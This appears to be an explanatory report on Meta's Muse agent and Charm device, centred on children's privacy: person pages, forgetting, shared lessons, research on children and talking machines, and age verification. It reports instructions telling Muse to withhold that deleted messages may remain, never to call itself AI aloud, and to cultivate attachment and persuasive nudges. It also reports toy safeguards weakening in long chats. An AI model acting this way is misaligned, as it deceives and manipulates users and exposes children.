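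Besides recording facts about the user, Muse is meant to infer the user's goals, including ones the user has "not said out loud", and note what kind of prompting works. TIME quotes an example from one of Muse's prompts: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The example doesn't describe a known person, but it gives a fair idea of what Meta wants Muse to record. Muse also reviews the day's conversations every night.

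A woman might ask Muse about rents in another city and, a week later, about the notice period in her employment contract, without having told anyone that she is thinking of leaving. Muse could record the move as a goal and, having noted that she answers messages late, bring it up at 10:30 p.m. She might welcome the help but dislike having the plan in writing on a phone that her children borrow. If one of those children chats to Muse on her phone, Muse may well add the child's wishes and habits to her page, since the account is hers.

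Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what matters to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. That describes a user who types that a friend is vegetarian, but it poorly describes a connected inbox, where the user chooses only to link the account and other people wrote most of the messages. In both cases the user makes the choice, rather than the person whose information Muse records.

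Meta has a reasonable case for giving Muse some kind of memory, since an assistant that had to ask for the name of a user's daughter every morning wouldn't be very useful. Hutchinson points out that Muse offers guidance on health, money and relationships, and therefore needs more personal data than Meta's other apps have. It is harder to say how much of this data has to concern other people, and whether Muse needs to record which relatives aren't speaking to each other in order to remind a user of a birthday.

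### A page for every person

Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) details WIRED's findings, which were based on internal instructions that Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had obtained and shared with the magazine. The instructions direct Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life", including family, partners, friends, colleagues, collaborators and people the user follows, some of whom the user may never have met. Each page is a private file that Muse consults, and other people can't look it up as they could a social media profile.

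A page may start out "sparse", and Muse fills it in under six headings: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. Muse should look for details such as where someone lives, what they do, their birthday, past trips, recent milestones and conflicts they have resolved. It should also follow matters that keep coming up, such as a move to a new apartment or a savings goal that two people share. It should assess how close the two people are, how they treat each other and what the relationship seems to need. Under Strengthening, Muse suggests ways to improve the relationship, such as a conversation starter or a reminder to ask how something went.

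Joshi told WIRED that Meta seemed to be "trying to know you like a friend", and called this creepy. The comparison is a little too favorable to Muse, because people generally know who their friends' friends are and have some idea of what gets repeated, whereas a non-user may not know that a page about them exists.

The instructions do require Muse to rely only on the evidence it has, and Meta considers an invented detail worse than a blank. This is a sensible guard against hallucination, but Muse can still misread real evidence. Tech Times quotes Carissa Véliz, an associate professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who worries about what AI systems infer from people "correctly or incorrectly". A correct inference can expose something a person never disclosed, and an incorrect one can stay associated with them.

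TIME and WIRED agree on the hourly updates and the inclusion of people who don't use Muse. Both were reading text that Meta wrote, so their agreement confirms the wording of the instructions but not how faithfully Muse follows them. Users are better placed to check, because they can open the files containing the instructions and Muse's notes in its file browser, or ask for a copy. David Singleton, the Meta vice president, has written that Meta wants people to be able to see these files. That openness is to Meta's credit, though TIME doubts that most users know about it.

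### What is known about children's pages

Nobody appears to have published a person page about a child. TIME's article and the accounts of WIRED's report give no specifics about children. The claim that Muse keeps pages on them is a strong inference from the general rule, because "every person in the user's life" ordinarily includes a son or daughter, and the instructions name family among the people to cover. Meta could have written an exception for minors that the journalists didn't mention. It didn't cite one in its reply to TIME, but the published exchange wasn't about children.

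*Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that during internal testing Muse accessed a child's private photos on iCloud, Apple's storage service. This is the one report of Muse accessing a particular child's data, and it needs better support because it comes from a short article on a small AI news site. Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns what Muse could open before the launch and doesn't establish that Muse recorded anything about the child.

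A researcher could easily test the inference by setting up an adult account, connecting an inbox full of messages about an invented child, and opening the files a few days later. A parent who already uses Muse can check the files in their own account.

### One family's inbox

In this hypothetical example, Paul connects his email account to Muse with permission to read but not to send. His nine-year-old son, Owen, lives during the week with his mother, Ruth, who is separated from Paul. Ruth doesn't use Muse. Paul's inbox holds two years of messages from Owen's school and from the clinic that treats Owen's asthma, along with Paul's replies and many emails with Ruth about weekends.

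If Muse followed its instructions, Owen's page might come to look like this:

| Heading | What Owen's page could contain |
|---|---|
| Facts | Nine years old; lives with Ruth on weekdays; name of his school; has asthma |
| History | Night in hospital in March; fell out with his friend Theo in October and made up a week later |
| The relationship | Paul's son; close, but they mostly see each other at weekends; Owen seems to need more warning when plans change |
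| In common | Football; a half-built model railway |
| Open Threads | Possible change of school in January, which Ruth opposes; inhaler review on the 14th |
| Strengthening | Ask how the new reading group is going; finish the railway before his birthday |

Some of this would do Owen good. A father who sees his son at weekends could use a reminder to ask about the reading group, and Owen would probably be pleased that he did. The entry about needing more warning is less reliable, because Muse might have drawn it from a single irritated email in which Ruth was really complaining about Paul. Similarly, if the clinic sent every family a leaflet on childhood anxiety, Muse might note that Owen is anxious. The rule against invention might not prevent this, since Muse would have had evidence for the note. No one would necessarily check it either, because Paul approves emails and purchases but not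 each line of a page.

Muse would also keep records on other people. Ruth would have her own page, which would probably include the arguments about weekends. Theo could have one too, because Paul mentioned him in a reply to the teacher, although Theo's parents may never have met Paul.

Paul could read all of this and export it. In a custody dispute, he would have an orderly record of the family's disagreements, drawn only from his side of the correspondence. Anyone who could get into his account could read it too, perhaps a new partner or Owen himself, who might be upset to learn what he "seems to need". According to Meta, other users' agents and its advertising systems would have no access. Only company policy would stop Meta's staff from reading the page, and parts of it could leave Paul's virtual machine whenever the model needed them for a task.

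Meta already collected information about people from other people before Muse existed. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, compared versions of Facebook's privacy policy for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The December 2025 version covers what others tell Meta's AI features about a user, including messages the user may have shared. If Ruth has a Facebook account, that policy at least warns her that this can happen. Owen is too young for an account, and Naidu mentions only information about users.

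Owen can do very little about his page. He has no account or settings, and he would first have to find out that his father uses Muse. Ruth can do little more. Krištopaitytė's article states that there is no way to opt out. If Ruth signed up to Muse, she would control her own agent's notes on Owen, but not those kept by Paul's agent. She could stop emailing Paul about their son, but separated parents can't sensibly do that, and the school and the clinic would still write to him. Whether she has a legal right to see or correct the page depends on where the family lives. In practice, her best option is to persuade Paul to act.

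### What "forget" leaves behind

Suppose Ruth persuades Paul, and he tells Muse to forget that Owen has asthma. Meta's spokesperson told TIME that people stay in control of their Muse and can always have it forget specific things. Meta makes the same promise in its launch post.

TIME found that the request may not erase the message in which the user first shared the information. If Paul typed a question about Owen's inhaler, Muse may delete its note on the asthma while the question stays in the chat. Muse's instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". They also tell Muse not to present the leftover message as something it failed to erase.

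Meta may have had an innocent reason for that wording. An agent's memory is separate from its chat history, and Meta may have wanted to stop Muse from apologising for something that isn't a fault. But someone who asks software to forget a child's illness would surely want to know what is left, and under this instruction Muse won't volunteer that information. Paul, or anyone else holding his phone, could still find the old message by scrolling up.

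Even if Paul told Muse to forget Owen's asthma, the clinic's messages would still be in his connected inbox, and Muse would still have permission to read them. Neither Meta's launch post nor TIME's article explains whether Muse can record a fact again after the user has told it to forget. If it can, a later update could put the asthma back on Owen's page. Paul would do better to disconnect the inbox first, then tell Muse to forget, and then check both the files and the chat. Paul would have to do all this, though the information is about Owen and Ruth was the one who objected.

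### Shared lessons

Muse also passes on some of what it learns. TIME quotes an instruction for agents on many virtual machines to "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. The agent should remove the user's name and other identifying information before sharing a lesson. Meta's spokesperson said the company de-identifies what the agents learn and uses it to improve the whole product, and that the lessons don't pass directly from one user's machine to another's.

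By that account, Paul's neighbour couldn't ask his own Muse about Owen, but something learned in Paul's household would still reach Meta. Meta hasn't made clear whether opting out of AI training also stops the shared lessons.

The privacy risk depends on what a lesson contains, and TIME doesn't reproduce one. The risk is small if all the lessons are like "Short reminders work better late in the evening," which identifies nobody. It is greater if Muse includes the circumstances that made the lesson useful, as in "A separated father of a nine-year-old boy with asthma responds well to reminders on Friday afternoons."

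That sentence contains no names, but whether it is anonymous depends on who reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all nine-year-olds are boys, a fifth have separated parents and a tenth have asthma, and that these traits are unrelated. Then one nine-year-old in a hundred fits the description. The United States has roughly four million nine-year-olds, so about 40,000 would match, and a stranger could not tell which one the lesson was about. Owen's school has 60 nine-year-olds, so the expected number of matches there is 0.6, and any child who fits is probably the only one. Owen's teacher and Theo's mother would recognise him at once.

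Each extra detail reduces the number of children the description could fit. Once it includes the night in hospital or the argument about changing schools, it might fit only one child in the town. Person pages consist largely of such details, and relationships are especially hard to disguise because few families have the same arrangement of people. Removing the names "Owen" and "Ruth" still leaves a boy, his separated parents, a disagreement about his school and a friend he fell out with in October.

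The lessons go to Meta and not to Owen's teacher, which lowers the risk considerably. But Meta already holds a lot of information from Facebook and Instagram about who is related to whom and where they live, and could in principle match a detailed lesson to a family. There is no evidence that it has done so or wants to.

The agent also does the first round of name removal, so a language model has to detect what might identify someone. It should usually handle names and addresses well enough. It is much less likely to remove mentions of asthma and a Friday handover, which together are enough to identify one boy in a particular school, because it has no information about the other pupils. Companies can reduce this problem by keeping only patterns found in many households, which would preserve the point about evening reminders and discard the one about the separated father. Meta's reply to TIME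 doesn't mention a minimum number of households.

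## What is the Muse Charm, and how do children respond to talking devices?

The Muse Charm is a palm-sized device for talking to Muse. It went on sale in the United States in early December 2026 for $299. People can buy one through Muse or at Meta Lab, the company's own shops, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). In the app, a user asks Muse for a Charm, and Muse places the order once the user approves. Like Muse, the device is for people aged 18 and over.

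The Muse Charm came out of Meta's superintelligence group and a new design lab led by Alan Dye, Apple's former head of interface design, according to a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle as *Meta Debuts Dedicated ‘Charm’ Device for Using Muse AI* (2026). Bloomberg and TechRadar both compared it to a Tamagotchi. When Zuckerberg unveiled the Charm in September, Fried (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* that Meta also plans to add Muse to its smart glasses.

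The Muse Charm resembles a 1990s toy. In *Meta Muse Charm*, Park (2026) lists a two-inch touchscreen, a camera on each side, a button with a fingerprint sensor, a battery that lasts up to 24 hours and a year of free 5G from Verizon. The device can't make phone calls. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg used one for a week to order food, book a haircut, post an Instagram Story and handle email. He found that it offered little beyond Muse's watch app and called it "version zero of something bigger".

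The 5G connection may matter more to parents than the cameras do. Parents who restrict a child's internet use generally do it through the child's phone or the home router. A Charm on Verizon's network would bypass both, since it needs a phone only for setup. However, few parents will buy a Charm as a small gift, because at $299 it costs about three times as much as the talking teddy bear Kumma did in 2025.

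### When the Charm listens

TechRadar's article warned of "always-on microphones and ambient recording". Meta disputes that description. Park reports that the company told CNBC the microphone and cameras come on only when the owner activates them, and that the Charm won't record by itself.

Meta sells the Muse Charm with the line "One press. Then ask for anything" and shows it listening after the owner presses the button. *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that a button on the side activates the AI and that voice is the main way to control it.

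If this is right, the Charm listens less than an ordinary smart speaker, which sometimes mistakes another word for its wake word and starts recording. A button avoids that problem. The experts in TechRadar's article were judging a device that Meta had shown on stage but not yet explained in detail. Meta has the stronger argument so far on the narrow question of the default setting.

This account of the Charm still relies on Meta's own statements. An outside tester could check it by connecting a Charm to a monitored Wi-Fi network, leaving it untouched in a room where people are talking, and measuring how much data it sends. Encryption would hide the content, but a steady stream of data during conversation and none during silence would strongly suggest that the Charm was listening. No such test appears to have been published by early December.

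Even with a button, the Charm can record ambient conversation, because it takes meeting notes. Meta shows the screen filling with live notes while people talk, which requires the microphone to stay on for the whole meeting and pick up everyone in range. This is continuous recording of other people, although the owner starts it and it isn't secret surveillance by Meta. Suppose a father is using the Charm to take notes on a work call at the kitchen table, and his daughter comes in upset about something that happened at school. The Charm only has to be on at that moment to catch what she tells him, and if her words end up in the notes, Muse can draw on them later.

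Park found no mention of a recording light on Meta's page for the Charm, though Meta's smart glasses have a small one. The Charm shows its notes on a two-inch screen, which helps only bystanders who can see the screen and read. Neither a light nor on-screen notes would give a toddler a useful warning, so she might not realise that the Charm was on. Park advises owners to tell people before taking notes, since some US states require everyone's consent.

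It is less clear what happens to the sound. Meta promises that fingerprint data stays on the device, but it can't easily promise the same for speech, because Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and a spoken request has to get there in some form. Meta's statement to CNBC covers when the microphone is on, but not whether Meta keeps the audio or only a transcript, or for how long. The difference matters for a child in the background, because a transcript of a meeting might leave out a voice that the audio preserves.

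The fingerprint sensor could be the Charm's best protection for children. If Muse activates only with the owner's fingerprint, a child who picks up the device can't use it. If anyone can start a conversation by pressing the button and the sensor only confirms purchases, the child can talk to an agent that can read a parent's email. Park writes that one press of the fingerprint button starts a conversation, which is consistent with either design.

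### Jolly and the instructions behind the voice

The Charm's screen mainly displays the Muse mascot, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026). The user therefore sees a face rather than the text thread shown in the phone app. The owner chooses the mascot's name, look and voice. An owner who dislikes Jolly can presumably make Muse look more sober, but making these choices may itself encourage attachment, because people tend to feel that something they have named and customized is theirs.

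How Muse talks probably matters more than how it looks. The internal instructions that TIME reviewed in October include the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." They tell Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up on inside jokes and memorable phrases. When Muse speaks aloud, it must never call itself "AI" and should avoid mentioning "lacking emotions or not being human".

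Some of this is defensible. A voice assistant that began every answer with a reminder that it was a language model would be tiresome, and an adult who has paid $299 for an AI device and set it up knows what it is. The instruction makes less sense for anyone else who hears the voice. A four-year-old in the back of the car who hears a friendly voice remind her mother about swimming lessons may not know that it is an AI.

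TIME doesn't report what Muse answers when someone sincerely asks whether it is a person, which is the most important case and would take a minute to test. TIME studied Muse two months before the Charm went on sale, so Meta may have written different instructions for the device. If Meta kept the earlier instructions, the Charm would remind people less often than any other version of Muse that they are talking to software, because voice is its main input. The replies from Meta that TIME published addressed memory and user control but not the personality instructions.

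The White Hatter foresaw this combination in September, when it described the Charm as a step toward portable companions that can "see, hear, remember, and respond". Whether children become attached to such a companion is a question psychologists were studying in other forms long before Muse.

### What children make of machines that talk

Children readily treat talking machines as social beings, even when they know they are talking to a machine. For *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Kahn, Kanda, Ishiguro and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in a game and shut it in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most children believed the robot was intelligent, had feelings, and could be a friend and keep a secret.

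But they didn't see the robot as a person. Most thought it was fine to buy and sell it, and that it wasn't entitled to wages or a vote. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children, but more than half still thought the robot had a mind. A hidden operator controlled what it said, which made it far more fluent than any real product in 2012. Language models have since closed that gap, so the result is probably more relevant now than it was then. Unlike the Charm, though, the robot was life-sized and could move.

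The finding about secrets bears directly on Muse because a child who confides in a parent's Charm, unlike one who confides in a diary or a teddy bear, is telling an agent with instructions to keep notes for the parent.

Children may also defer to machines when adults don't. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read, Trippas and Belpaeme asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, an easy task. Sometimes three small robots gave a wrong answer first. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, scored 87% on their own and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. Adults ignored the robots. A single Charm exerts less social pressure than three robots that agree, and judging line lengths is very different from taking advice about friends or food. But the difference between children and adults is a reason to doubt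 that a product tested only on adults is safe for a child.

Talking devices can benefit children. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (2022), Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding about as much when the agent asked them as when the adult did. The researchers had built the agent for this one story, with questions that suited the children's age. Muse has no such design, and a bedtime story from the Charm would depend on whatever the model produced at the time. The study shows that talking to a machine isn't harmful in itself, and that much depends on what the maker designed it to do.

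There is much less research on toys that run on modern language models. For *AI in the Early Years* (2026), Goodacre and Gibson at the University of Cambridge watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, a soft toy with a built-in chatbot. Some children hugged it and told it they loved it, but it responded poorly. It answered one "I love you" with a reminder to keep to its guidelines, and when another child said "I'm sad", it cheerfully changed the subject. The researchers worried that children would go to such a toy for comfort and not get any, although the early-years staff they consulted also saw some promise for language practice.

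Fourteen children are too few to establish how common any of this is, and none of them lived with the toy for months. Even so, the study is awkward for Meta. Muse runs on a more capable model and is instructed to be warm and to make the relationship feel continuous, so it would probably give a better answer to "I love you" than Gabbo did. That would spare the child a hurtful moment but also remove one of the clumsy replies that remind children that the toy doesn't understand them.

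### Teenagers and warm language

The most relevant experiment for Muse's voice instructions concerns slightly older children. Kim, Xie and Yang, in *"I am here for you"* (2025), showed two versions of a chatbot's conversation about an everyday social problem to 284 young people aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In one version the chatbot used warm, first-person language that suggested commitment, and in the other it was open about not being human and kept to information. The young people more often preferred the warm version and rated it as more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, though they found the two about equally helpful. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the plain version.

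That last comparison is useful because a parent deciding whether to leave a Charm lying around will judge it by how it seems to an adult. The equal ratings for helpfulness also weaken the argument that an assistant needs to sound like a friend to do its job. Young people who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than the others did. This doesn't establish that warm chatbots cause such problems, since lonely teenagers may just like them more. That would also be worrying, because the chatbots would appeal most to those with the fewest people to turn to. Participants read a transcript instead of talking to a chatbot, so the study measured first impressions and not attachment.

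For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which it described as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal. It found that 72% had tried one, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and a third had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person.

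Other findings from the same survey are reassuring for parents. About 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, and 39% had used social skills in real life that they had practised with an AI. Because the teenagers reported on themselves at a single point in time, the survey can't establish whether companions made anyone lonelier or more confident. It is also unclear whether Muse meets the survey's definition of a companion, since Meta sells it for errands, which would exclude it, but instructs it to build a relationship, which would not.

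A trial with adults suggests that people can come to depend on an assistant even if it isn't sold as a companion. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), had 981 people talk to ChatGPT over four weeks, assigning each to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever version they had. The researchers didn't control how long anyone talked, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The voice versions seemed to help people who used them moderately, but this advantage faded among the heaviest users. The result applies to the adults Meta sells to, and no comparable trial has followed children.

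### Tests and leaks of AI toys

Unlike experiments with children, product tests show what a device will do when someone tests its limits. U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The worst was Kumma, the $99 teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model. It told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual kinks in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on, which matters because children can talk to a toy for a long time. The maker suspended sales and OpenAI cut off its access, but the bear was soon back on the market.

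PIRG also found that some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go. Grok, a talking rocket from the toy company Curio that is unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, listened whenever it was switched on and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. By Meta's account, the Charm is more restrained than this toy, which is sold for preschoolers.

These tests were small, and the testers were adults trying to provoke bad answers, so the results don't show how often a child would hear one. Kumma's failures are also an imperfect guide to Muse, which has a different model and different safeguards. But safeguards can weaken during long conversations with language models in general, including Muse. It is reasonable to expect Meta to test for this, but it has less reason to test how Muse answers a six-year-old's questions, because its rules don't allow children that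 young to use Muse.

Toy companies have also exposed what children said to their toys. In January 2026 WIRED reported that the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had found more than 50,000 chat records from Bondu, a talking plush dinosaur, open to anyone who signed in with a Google account. The records included children's names and birth dates. Bondu quickly fixed the flaw and added proper authentication. Meta has far more security staff than a toy start-up, and Muse's separate virtual machines should make a leak on this scale much harder. But a parent's Muse may hold emails from the school and the clinic as well as what the child has said.

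In 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, as a hidden surveillance device and told parents to destroy it, because a stranger within Bluetooth range could listen through it. The regulator objected partly to the disguise, since people near a doll don't expect a microphone. That concern applies less to the Charm's buyers, who know what they have bought, than to a visiting child, who sees a smiling furry creature on someone's keys and may not expect it to contain a microphone.

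## Does the 18+ rule keep children out?

It is unclear what stops children from using Muse if they ignore its age rule. *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, states that Muse's supplementary terms, which Meta last updated on 8 September 2026, require users to be at least 18, or older where local rules demand it.

More depends on this rule than on most age limits, because Meta lets Muse talk about sex. In October the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers asked Muse for explicit messages and got them. According to 林, a Meta spokesperson replied that adults can choose such conversations and that the company doesn't block lawful adult behaviour. Loupia (2026), in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, also describes Meta as defending explicit chat in an agent reserved for adults. The policy is coherent if all users are adults, but Muse will presumably treat a 14-year-old with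 an account as an adult too. By November Cole was reporting that Muse would sext in the role of real people.

### What a child would have to get past

Meta's launch post mentions neither the age limit nor an age check. Its promise that "anyone can use it out of the box" refers to technical skill, not age. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*, a guide for new British users, gives the limit but describes no check. Muse may well have one, and Meta's practice on its other products is the best guide to what it might be.

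The simplest check is a box for the user's date of birth. It costs nothing, but it stops only children who enter their real date of birth and don't try again with an earlier year.

For its Quest virtual reality headsets, Meta asks for a birthday and may then ask for an identity document or a card payment. It charges the card $1 and refunds it within about a week. A card payment is harder to fake than a birthday, but it is only weak evidence of age, since some teenagers have debit cards and others could use a parent's. Many people on Muse's free tier may never have a reason to enter a card.

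Muse could also take the user's age from an existing Meta account. Having such an account doesn't show that someone is an adult, because Meta lets people open one at 13 and lets parents open one for a child of 10 to 12. According to *Meta account*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, people can create the account with an email address or by logging in through Facebook or Instagram. If a child gave Instagram a false age, Muse could therefore end up using it. Titania Jordan of Bark Technologies, a company that works on children's online safety, told Good Morning America that Instagram still makes entering a fake age "incredibly easy".

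A false age given years earlier can also make a child appear to be an adult. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13 to join Instagram, her account will give her age as 18 when she is 15. If Muse relied on the birth date on that account, she could then sign up without lying again.

Meta would prefer app stores to check ages before anyone downloads an app. Google answered that this would miss desktop computers and devices that families share (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). Google runs one of those stores and has its own reasons to object, but the objection applies to Muse, which also works on a website and inside WhatsApp, an app a teenager may have had for years.

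### Guessing age from behaviour

Meta also uses technology to look for likely teenagers on its social apps, even if they have listed an adult birthday, according to its *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*. On Instagram, the system analyzes posts about birthdays and school, what people like or linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. According to Ortutay, someone who is never online during school hours is probably of school age. Meta's AI also examines photos for general signs of age, such as height and bone structure.

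This kind of check is harder to fool than a birth date box, because a child has to keep up the pretence for months instead of one minute. But it needs time to gather evidence, so it can't do much about a new account. It also produces a probability, so Meta has to decide how sure it must be before acting. When Meta extended the method to Facebook and Messenger in October 2025, it conceded that "no system is perfect", according to WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025).

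Age prediction would be harder to use on Muse. Parents' connected inboxes are full of messages about homework, school trips and children's birthday parties, so a system that treats talk of school as a sign of youth could flag many parents as minors. It would have little evidence about a teenager who connects no accounts and asks only for help with a cover letter. Searching a user's stored data for signs of age would also conflict with Meta's policy against accessing it. Meta could perhaps run the age check inside the virtual machine and send out only the result, but even that would be a limited exception to its privacy promises.

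If Meta finds a minor on Muse, it has fewer options than on Instagram, where it can move a 15-year-old who claimed to be an adult into a restricted teenage account. If it suspects that an Instagram user is too young to have an account at all, it deactivates the account until the user submits identification or a video to an outside verification company, according to SAN's *Meta announces new age-verification safeguards, but the kids aren’t having it*. Muse has no teenage version, so deactivating the account in the same way is the natural choice. Meta's launch post doesn't explain what would then happen to the files Muse had built up or the accounts the child had linked. A mistaken suspension would also do more harm than on Instagram, because an adult could lose access to the agent while it was changing their flights.

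### Faces and documents

Many video selfie checks use facial age estimation. The software estimates a person's age by comparing features of their face with patterns it has learned from people of known age. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need to identify the person. Companies such as Yoti and Persona provide these checks to Meta, Roblox and others.

Matt Kaufman, the chief safety officer of the gaming site Roblox, said in 2025 that its system can estimate the age of people between about 5 and 25 to within one or two years. Ortutay notes that some users have reported errors and that some experts doubt the technology's reliability, especially for women and some racial or ethnic groups. Even if Kaufman is right, the check is less useful for people close to the age limit. With a two-year error, the system would still recognize a nine-year-old as a child, but it could easily mistake a 17-year-old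 for an adult or a 19-year-old for a minor.

A company can allow for errors in age estimates from faces by setting the threshold above the legal age. Suppose the estimate is never more than two years out and Muse accepts only faces that look at least 20. No 17-year-old would pass on their own face, but many people aged 18 to 21 would fail and have to prove their age another way. A higher threshold also wouldn't stop a child who persuades an older brother to sit in front of the camera.

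An identity document is the only one of these methods that establishes a birth date. Meta already accepts documents for age checks on its social apps and promises to delete them within 30 days. Quest users without government identification can use alternatives such as a student card or library card, which are easier to get and usually weaker evidence of age. A document also doesn't prove who is submitting it, so a child can use a photo of a parent's driving licence unless the company matches it to a live face.

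Many adults understandably dislike handing over documents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objects that every method of age verification makes users give up sensitive information that links their offline identity to their online activity, and that others can then leak, hack or misuse it. Email reveals much more than a passport does, so this objection is weaker for people who have already let Muse read theirs than for cautious users who have connected no accounts and would now have to upload a passport to ask an everyday question.

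### Stopping children means stopping adults

An age check that relies on an estimate lets in some minors and wrongly stops some adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for Muse accounts and 5% of them are minors. The check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly stops 5% of the adults. These rates are invented for the example.

The check catches 45,000 of the 50,000 minors among the applicants and lets 5,000 through. It also stops 47,500 of the 950,000 adults. A check that sounds quite accurate therefore stops slightly more adults than children, because far more of the applicants are adults.

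Meta could adjust the check in either direction, with results something like these:

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly stopped | Minors who get in | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 1% | 12,500 | 9,500 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 5,000 | 47,500 |
| Strict | 98% | 15% | 1,000 | 142,500 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one keeps out another 4,000 minors and stops another 95,000 adults, or about 24 adults for each child. Whether that is worth it depends on what the child would see and how much the check inconveniences the adults. Asking 24 adults for a quick selfie to keep one 12-year-old away from sexual role-play seems fair to many parents, but asking for passports is harder to defend, especially if the child is a few weeks short of 18.

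The appeal process matters almost as much as the first check, because a careless one may make a good check little better than a mediocre one. In the middle case, suppose a tenth of the 47,500 adults asked for a document give up, and a tenth of the 45,000 minors asked for one get through with a borrowed document. Meta loses 4,750 legitimate users, and the number of minors who get in rises from 5,000 to 9,500.

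Meta has a commercial reason to prefer lenient age checks, since it loses a customer whenever an adult abandons the sign-up, and a minor who gets in looks like any other new user. The August settlement with the states, in a case about Facebook and Instagram, pushes Meta to be stricter on those platforms. It sets specific goals for how often Meta's systems may mistake a minor for an adult, requires regular outside audits, and gives the company a year to refine its approach. If Meta removes a child under 13, it will also check the ages of that child's friends. Muse would benefit indirectly from these commitments if it takes users' ages from their Facebook and Instagram accounts.

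Roblox eases the trade-off by asking for a face scan only from players who want to chat with others. Meta could similarly keep a light check for ordinary tasks and require a stronger one before Muse will discuss sex. Far fewer adults would have to prove their age, and those who did would know why. This wouldn't address the other objections, since a child who got past the light check could still confide in Muse and become attached to it.

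### How many children get past age checks

Nearly a third of UK children surveyed for a report by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, admitted to having bypassed an age check, according to SAN. The true share could be higher, since some children presumably didn't admit it. But the figure covers age checks in general, and a 12-year-old who says she is 13 to join a social network hasn't necessarily tried to enter a service for adults.

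EMARKETER's *Meta debuts global teen safety controls amid legal crackdown* reports that Meta removed about 550,000 minors' accounts from Instagram, Facebook and Threads in response to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and similar rulings elsewhere. This shows that Meta can remove young users in large numbers when a government requires it, but not how many accounts it missed. Many of the removed accounts may have belonged to 14- and 15-year-olds who gave their real age and had broken no rule until the law changed.

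Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for Muse. The general surveys are a poor substitute because Muse is new and its main attractions, such as booking travel and answering email, have little appeal for a 13-year-old. A 15-year-old may be much more interested in the fact that it will discuss sex. If minors held even 1% of the 10 million accounts Zuckerberg reported in October, that would be 100,000 young people.

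Meta could estimate the share of account holders who are under 18 without identifying anyone. It could offer a random sample of them a reward for completing a strong age check, then publish the share who turned out to be minors. Minors would refuse more often than adults, so the published figure would be a minimum.

### Children who never sign up

A perfect check at sign-up would still miss a child who uses an adult's account. The parent has passed the check honestly, and the child only has to pick up the parent's phone or use the family computer. If the parent talks to Muse through WhatsApp, it appears in the list with their other chats.

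Muse's requests for approval protect an adult from its mistakes, but they do little to stop a child who is holding the phone, because the child can answer them. If a nine-year-old asks Muse to order a building set from Argos, one of the British shops that Meta names as a partner, Muse should ask before buying it, but she can tap yes. A parent may also have set Muse to ask less often. The BBC's technology editor, who used Muse for a week, found the constant requests for permission reassuring but annoying, according to KBY Technologies, and could reduce them by giving the agent more freedom in the settings. British regulators advise people to consider starting an agent in its most limited mode, which is good advice for any household where children know the phone's passcode.

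A Charm makes sharing even easier. A parent could set one up and hand it to a child, for a few minutes in the car or for good. The fingerprint sensor may prevent casual borrowing, but it is a weaker barrier when the parent wants the child to have the device and can unlock it. Unlike a teenager who lies about their age, these parents may not know about the rule, because they may think of the Charm as a clever toy and never have read the terms.

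Meta handles this problem better on its Quest headsets. An eligible parent can give an existing account to a child, and Meta turns it into a supervised profile that has features suited to the child's age and requires parental approval. No one under ten can have an account. Muse has no known equivalent. A simpler step would be a lock on Muse itself, separate from the phone's, so that a child who borrows the phone for a game can't open the agent.

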